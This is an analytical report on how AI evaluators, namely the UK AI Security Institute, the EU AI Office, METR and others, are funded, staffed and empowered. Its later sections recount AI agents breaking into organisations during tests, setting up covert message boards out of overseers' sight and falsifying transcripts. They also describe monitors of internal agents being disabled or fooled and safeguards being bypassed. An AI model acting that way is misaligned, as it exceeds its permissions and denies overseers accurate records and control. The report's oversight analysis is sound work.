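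GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's blog post on the test gives a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The cyber-defence agency still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A government can act on such a finding without the developer's consent.

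### Does AI make testing cheaper?

At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000, which is trivial given AISI's budget. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling quickly, so repeating the test should cost less in future.

But the runs were a small part of the test's cost. If, for illustration, five Level 5 specialists had spent the five months building Zero Energy, their pay and pensions would have come to about £266,000 ($354,000), roughly 175 times the cost of the runs.

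AISI had expected the network to resist attack for some time, according to Faisal, but the models beat it at the first attempt. AISI can still use it to test weaker models, or add defenders and switch the safeguards back on, but it will need a harder test to measure how much better the next model is. When models improve faster, each expensive test can distinguish between fewer of them.

Supervising models during tests also costs money. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI changed its procedures in response. An evaluator that tests dangerous abilities has to contain and monitor the models, and the price of a run doesn't cover that work.

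AI might eventually take over the expensive parts. Coding agents can presumably write much of the software for a simulated network, and AISI already favours applicants who are willing to use AI tools every day. Judgement is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model's choices matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, so the model closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and human performance.

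Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing, although the same model had broken into Zero Energy every time. With only 92 pairs, the low score could be bad luck, but it doesn't suggest progress.

The difference may be that hacking has a clear result. A model either gets into the network or it doesn't, so developers can train it on many such tasks and an evaluator can score it automatically. Even experts often disagree about whether a safety proposal is any good. *TASTE* is only indirect evidence about an evaluator's job, because choosing between research proposals isn't the same as deciding whether a company's safety plan is adequate. But the two tasks seem similar enough that AISI shouldn't plan on replacing its senior staff with AI. For now, AI is reducing the cost of the part of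 testing that was already cheapest, so most of the total cost is unchanged.

### No power over access or release

AISI's access to models has improved a great deal since its first year. In May 2024 a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute couldn't access developers' future models, as Research Professional News reported. It now gets many models before release, but only because the developers agree. Asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models early, the government declined to give a "running commentary" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This secrecy, which would cost nothing to end, weakens the voluntary system because a developer that refuses to be tested risks little damage to its reputation if nobody outside government knows.

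Stopping a release is a bigger problem. Another question that month was what the government could do if AISI judged that a model might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to sector-specific laws such as the Procurement Act, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. That would stop a ministry from buying the model, but the company could still sell it to everyone else.

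The House of Lords debated a real case in June, involving Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. One peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including one that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but didn't address the claim that Anthropic had ignored its findings. When the peer asked for a power to delay launches, the minister defended the existing system of sector regulators (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If the peer was right, AISI did the first two of the four steps well and told Anthropic what it had found, but Anthropic alone decided how to respond.

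By then the US government had already used its export-control powers. By one peer's account, it gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who wasn't a US citizen. The minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide. The intervention was crude, and the debate doesn't establish that the American centre's tests prompted it. But it is a good example of legal power mattering more than an evaluator's budget, because the country that could pull a model was the one with the much poorer testing centre.

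MPs have since pressed for such powers in Britain. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of a legal right of access to models and the lack of a power to stop their deployment.

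The main argument against giving AISI these powers, as with the American centre, is that developers would share less with it. AISI has a lot to lose, since it says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. It seems to prefer the present arrangement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers and wants to help the industry agree on good practice.

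The argument has some merit, but it works best for developers that are already careful. A careless developer has the most to lose from an honest test and can decline it. One compromise would be to leave AISI as a tester and give another body the power to delay a release. Developers would be somewhat less frank, because they would still worry about what AISI passed on to that body, but they couldn't avoid the test.

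The government hasn't gone that far. On November 30, after receiving a letter from AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He read part of the letter aloud to MPs, including a warning that AI could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control" it (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and published the letter the same day. AISI can get bad news to the top of government and, in this case, to the public. But this warning was about the whole industry, and such a warning is easier to publish than a finding that a particular company's next product is unsafe.

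The government also has its own reasons to keep developers happy. Its October package includes a new AI biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits cost the companies less than their list price, but the headline figure still exceeds the £120 million in new funding for AISI. A minister deciding whether to seek new powers over either company would also have to consider this gift.

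### Staff who come from developers, and where they go

AISI got much of its expertise by hiring people who had worked for the companies it tests. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team and was also advising the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Few people have worked on frontier models without working for a frontier developer, and someone who has built a model's safeguards has a good idea of where to look for weaknesses in them.

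People also leave. By October Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation he had co-founded, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). He gave evidence alongside independent researchers, and the developers had a separate session. Anthropic's witness there was Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who had been Sunak's Downing Street chief of staff when Sunak's government created AISI.

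Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

Neither Booth-Smith nor Clifford tested models for AISI, so their cases are better evidence about Anthropic's connections in government than about the people who run evaluations. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may be lenient with it. This concern is reasonable because even AISI's best-paid staff could expect a large pay rise by moving to one.

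There isn't much sign of it in AISI's results. AISI reported that OpenAI's newest model could break into AISI's hardest network, and disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had misbehaved in its tests. If the peer's account is right, it also found serious holes in Anthropic's safeguards before launch. The first finding is weak evidence, because a developer may not mind hearing that its model is the most capable. The other two are stronger evidence, since no company wants to hear that its safeguards failed.

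Finding hard-to-find flaws may help an evaluator's career, because developers need people who can do it. Calling for a law that would let the government block a release doesn't demonstrate that skill and would annoy a future employer. Capture may therefore affect AISI's test results less than the policies its staff are willing to support. AISI's reluctance to impose requirements could be a sign of capture, but it could equally be because AISI needs developers' goodwill to get access to their next models, or because it works for a government that has chosen a voluntary system.

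Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. AISI could publish how many of its technical staff join from or leave for developers each year, and keep staff off tests of a company they recently worked for or are negotiating with. Outsiders could then check whether its reports were less critical of the companies that hire the most of its staff.

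## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has most of the legal powers that AISI lacks, but few technical staff to use them. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, passed in 2024. Its AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Office is a good test of what legal power can achieve with little technical expertise, but its enforcement powers only began on August 2, 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

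### What the Commission can do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If a model could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with a biological attack or escaping human control, the developer must also assess and reduce these "systemic" risks.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers under each article. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If those aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access, including to source code. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts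 the maximum for Alphabet, Google's owner, at more than €9 billion.

Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% ceiling on fines for developers that refuse to provide documents or access as for other breaches, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusals, 1% or €7.5 million. With a lower ceiling, a developer with damaging records could do better by withholding them and paying the smaller fine.

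The fine can reach 3% of turnover, but the chance of paying it may be small. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If each of the four chances in the inspection formula is 50%, the expected fine is €37.5 million, and if each is 80%, it is about €246 million. A recall could hurt the developer more than the fine. If it made a fifth of its sales in the EU and had to withdraw its models there for six months, it would lose about €2 billion in revenue. However, the Commission may hesitate to order a recall because European customers would lose access to the models.

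The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the Office's "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where these fail. Dialogue costs little, which suits a small office, and developers may be more open in private. But, as with the American centre's private reports, outsiders can't tell whether the dialogues work.

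### Staff

The Office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It took about two years to reach that number.

| Date | Total staff | Details |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Another 35 planned by the end of the year |
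| July 2026 | 145 | 34 in regulation and compliance, 38 in AI safety |

The first row comes from Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, the second from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the third from a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The total is a poor guide to enforcement because half the staff work in the Office's other four teams. The Office also promotes AI innovation and handles international coordination, so its work isn't limited to enforcement.

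Meanwhile, a recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, has expanded the Office's work. As well as models, the Office now has to supervise AI products, such as chatbots, whose maker also built the underlying model. It is also responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 contract positions, all for the compliance and safety teams, are expected to become available during 2027. National governments may resist. The Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) favours "stable staffing levels" across the EU institutions and proposes taking €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital projects. If the Office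 fills all 38 posts, the two teams will have 110 people.

That is still well below the two best-known estimates of what the Office needs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two teams should have at least 200 people. This was a lawmaker's judgement, made when he counted only about 30 people working on the Act. The think tank Pour Demain compared the Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead, and recommended at least 160 people by 2030. Its figure, which Christoph reports, covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, while the compliance team in Voss's figure also has other duties.

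A rough calculation suggests that both numbers are reasonable. Suppose there are eight frontier developers, and the Office needs one person for each of 30 smaller developers and 40 people for management, complaints and its other enforcement duties. A staff of 160 would leave about 11 people for each frontier developer, and 200 would leave about 16. A staff of 110 would leave five for each, and the present 72 would leave only two people for all eight. These assumptions are invented, but the calculation shows why the Office can't treat every company alike. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems right, since a missed copyright summary does much less damage than a missed flaw in a frontier model.

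### Pay and hiring

Transformer found recent job advertisements at the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look, but even the top one is well below AISI's maximum of about $193,000. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to match a better offer. Giving all 38 people on the safety team another $100,000 a year would cost $3.8 million. The Commission could afford this, but it would need something like AISI's technical allowance to pay it.

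The nationality rules may be a bigger obstacle. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and according to Transformer there is also political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The citizenship requirement rules out most Americans and Britons, whatever the salary, and so a large share of the people who have worked at frontier developers. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says the pool of European AI talent is very small, and the experts often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Higher pay would attract some of them back.

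Hiring also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. During 2025, at least two of the Office's staff left for AISI.

The Office has still hired some good people, including Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI and Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford and RAND. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

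### Borrowed expertise

The Commission can partly make up for a small staff by hiring contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six contracts. Hiring them avoids the Commission's pay scales and slow recruitment. But an evaluator who helps the Commission build a case against a company might not get to see that company's next model. The Office also needs enough skilled staff of its own to judge the contractors' work.

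The Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model, and the Office can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. The experts have other jobs. If each gave two days a month, they would add about as much labour to the team of 38 as six or seven full-time employees, so the panel is more useful for spotting problems than for investigating them.

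Another substitute is to make developers bring in their own outside testers. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a company can comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares, while X has signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta has signed none of it. The Commission says it will trust signatories more and that other companies can expect more requests for information.

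Under the safety and security chapter, a developer should have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as another model whose risks it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, the exception for failed searches could excuse a lot of missing tests.

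After release, the developer should give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow some rules of conduct. These are good terms, and they address access and reporting problems that a bigger budget wouldn't solve.

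But the Code does much less about funding. The developer appoints the evaluator for the tests that go into its own risk assessment and will normally pay for them, which is again the client-pays arrangement. Evaluators with free access after release are more independent, but free access doesn't cover their salaries. The Office must rely largely on what developers tell it about these arrangements. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about computing use and test results.

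### The levy on online platforms

The Commission already has a way to make large technology companies pay for their own supervision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, puts an annual fee on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates what it will spend on supervising them and divides the bill roughly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the year before. Leaving aside some details, the fee for a service is

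fee = the smaller of C × (u / U) and 0.0005 × profit,

where C is the Commission's total cost, u is the service's average number of monthly users in the EU, and U is the sum of these numbers for all the services.

The fees platforms paid for DSA supervision in 2023 came to about €45 million, close to the AI Office's early budget of €46.5 million. A platform can't lower its fee by being on good terms with its supervisor. The money goes to DSA supervision rather than the general budget, so the Commission can hire people for that work without competing with other EU spending, such as farm subsidies.

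Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. Meta complained, among other things, that a company with no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, so the others pay more. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation. The court let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this, and the levy itself survived. The main lesson for an AI levy is to put the whole formula into law at the start.

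The AI Act has no such levy on model developers. Copying the DSA's formula wouldn't work well, because OpenAI makes large losses and would pay nothing. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much supervision a frontier developer needs, since a model can be dangerous before it has any users. A charge based on computing or on research spending would fit better. If an official costs €200,000 a year with overheads, Pour Demain's 160 people would cost €32 million. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's spending alone would more than cover that. Developers would no doubt object to an EU levy based on what they spend in California. A levy also wouldn't change the pay scales or the citizenship rule, so the Commission would have to change those or spend much of the money on contractors.

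### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These requests are a good use of a small staff because writing a question takes much less work than answering it, although somebody still has to judge the answers.

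*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said AI developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls. By then OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had got into three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Office's legal power let it do something AISI couldn't, because neither company was free to ignore the questions.

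In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It hadn't fined either company or ordered any change to a model.

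The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies because the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg, whose report Stanciuc relays, that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has a reasonable argument, since Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. If the Commission loses, the Office will have strong powers over models on the market but very weak ones over models that developers are still testing, and hiring more staff won't change that.

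Politics could also stop the Office from acting. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Fining OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute, and the officials who decide on the fine will have to consider that risk as well as the quality of the Office's evidence.

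Even a successful case could be slow. Under the DSA, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models would be long out of date. The AI Act offers a faster route: a developer can propose commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding without a fine. But the Office would need staff who could judge whether the commitments were technically adequate and then check that the developer kept them.

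## Independent evaluators and the people who fund them

Private evaluators do much of the outside testing that governments and the public rely on, and many are non-profits that live on donations. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It takes no money from AI companies, and in six months of 2026 it raised about seven times CAISSI's annual budget. This comes close to solving the problem of evaluators being paid by the developers they test, but METR still depends on developers for access, which limits both what it can find out and what it can publish.

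### METR

METR is a non-profit incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. It began inside another research group and became independent around the end of 2023. It first measured what AI agents could do on their own. It now also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice.

METR's listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run from TED), people at the trading firm Jane Street, several large foundations and AISI. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. That is slightly less than AISI gets in a year, though commitments can cover several years.

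METR can pay much more than a government body. In 2025 it advertised $276,000 to $420,000 for senior research engineers and scientists, and the top of that range is more than twice AISI's maximum salary. As a charity, it can't offer shares, which make up most of the pay at Anthropic. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree because AI companies were offering so much.

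According to the same post, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. An evaluator can adopt stricter rules more easily when it has plenty of other funding on offer.

METR accepts a lot of free use of developers' models. With $71 million in commitments, it could presumably pay for most of this. Access to unreleased models and internal records matters more, and METR can't simply buy it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation without human permission, but couldn't hide a large one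 from an active investigation. METR expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did something fairly close to what METR had described. METR had tested and reported well, but it had no power to make any company act on the warning.

Some critics doubt METR's independence for reasons other than its funding. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff for this and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that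 a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

The point about authority is right, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The social ties are harder to judge. They give staff a reason to be gentle, but nearly everyone with the relevant skills knows people at the developers, so a strict rule would disqualify much of the field. METR has also produced findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. In March, one of its researchers spent three weeks testing the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The result was less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored their notes. In October, METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring too.

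### Apollo Research and other evaluators

Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models scheme against the people in charge of them, has received money from some AI developers through an intermediary. It is one of 11 organisations that shared more than $5 million in grants from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, and all four contributed to the fund. Apollo's grant pays for tools that detect scheming by AI agents. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a contract to evaluate OpenAI's next model, because the grant doesn't depend on what Apollo concludes about any one company.

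Two commercial firms, Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights, received grants in the same round, Faculty's for automated tests of biosecurity risks. A firm with customers outside AI safety can survive losing a developer's contract, while a small non-profit might not. But the firm may hope to sell the developer other services, and its owners expect a profit. Whether a commercial evaluator is more independent than a non-profit therefore depends on who its customers are. Non-profits can sell services too. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, charges industry partners for some of its work.

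Epoch AI is unusually open about its donations. Its *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, including three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026 that total about $26 million. FAR.AI, another safety research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, also partly from Coefficient Giving (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Even the richest of these organisations has far less money than a developer, but several now have more than the US government's testing centre.

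### Who pays for the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and traces each evaluation they cite to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them get money from developers they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the funding is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

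The organisations' own lists of supporters show the overlap. The table includes AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing. Its funders appear in Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

| Funder | Some of the organisations it supports |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI, FAR.AI, AVERI |
| Schmidt Sciences | METR, FAR.AI, AI Safety Fund |
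| Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR, FAR.AI |
| Packard Foundation | METR, AI Safety Fund |
| Geoff Ralston, former president of Y Combinator | METR, AVERI |

Relying on a few philanthropists is less worrying than relying on developers, because a foundation doesn't normally lose money when a model fails a test. But a donor who owned shares in a developer might, and lists of donors don't show what they have invested in. The field is also fragile, because several organisations would have to shrink at once if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

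The study can count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. It also can't count tests that developers left out of their system cards, and those may be the ones that went badly. The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their depth, since a quick automated test and three weeks of work inside a company each count as one.

Developers' control over what system cards include may also distort which outside findings get attention. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used "somewhat scary" results about their models' abilities to their own advantage. For example, a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that the model is capable. An evaluator that mostly measures abilities can therefore stay on good terms with developers more easily than one that mostly looks for weaknesses in their safeguards.

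### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of what an unpaid outsider can do. No public authority ordered it. METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, and METR and OpenAI reached an agreement the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

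OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records that METR read came from the last week. The agreement listed seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI's own conduct was mostly out of scope, and METR had to leave out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. METR had wanted such investigations to explain how the agents' motives arose in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

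Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research did the work at OpenAI's offices. The original plan allowed two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, received 200 more, and got the full record of the agents' messages late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't reach confident conclusions, because they didn't know how much of the evidence they had.

On its second visit, METR found a way to check how much of the relevant activity its transcripts covered. It drew a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the agent that had written each of the 15. Only three of those agents were in its transcripts. With such a small sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited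 METR back for a third visit and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simpler and broader search. METR estimated that the agents in this final set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

This check cost almost nothing, and it increased the share of the evidence investigated from less than a third to nearly all. It needed skilled investigators who could publish the limits of what they had seen. OpenAI had good reason to supply more data, since METR would otherwise have reported that the data were incomplete. But OpenAI could have refused, and METR could not have forced it to comply.

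#### What the investigation cost

METR took no payment from OpenAI, the company it was investigating, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credits, which were probably the most expensive part of the investigation. The labour probably cost less, since three people working for four weeks at the top of METR's 2025 pay scale would earn about $97,000.

METR could have covered $400,000 from its own funds, but OpenAI's permission was harder to replace. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast METR could run the company's models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million (a token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word). It also switched off filters that had blocked some of the analysis.

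METR had little choice but to use AI to read the transcripts. If the average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 70 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. The model made errors that METR didn't notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data, and it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule this out. Evaluators may need a way to analyse confidential records with a model that wasn't made by the developer they are investigating, though that developer might resist this for fear of leaks.

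METR couldn't question the main internal model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. It also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no evidence to the contrary. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR found no sign of larger tampering but couldn't rule it out.

#### What METR could publish

METR could outline the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and METR could say whether the redactions mattered. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's confidential report to the company. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

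A footnote is more worrying than the redactions. In it, METR writes that it was conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for admitting the influence. But it had no fee to lose and still had to consider whether it would be invited back, which is clear evidence that refusing a developer's money doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

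The limits on scope soon mattered, because outsiders working from public websites, with no access to OpenAI, found something important that the official investigators had no mandate to look for. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR's work, and asked whether the company had refused any requests for data. OpenAI researchers had told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but their agreement didn't cover investigating that pattern.

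Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and could bring in groups like METR to help. This would fix the scope problem, because the investigators would choose the questions and the dates. It would also make METR's skills more valuable, since a government body would probably struggle to hire the same people.

METR's more recent work at Anthropic shows how much a developer can withhold from the public even when it gives an evaluator deep access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, a legitimate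 worry that also suits its commercial interests. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers still have to take its conclusions largely on trust, so METR's reputation matters more than if they could check the evidence.

### Standards for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes common rules to replace such privately negotiated terms. Its four assurance levels indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

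| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | Best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted and covers a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
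| 4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's investigation of OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any row. METR read raw transcripts and questioned nine researchers, which goes well beyond ordinary testing and looks like level 2. But level 2 also calls for a review of the whole company, and OpenAI had excluded its safeguards from the investigation.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard terms would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures, and the developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, since a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days.

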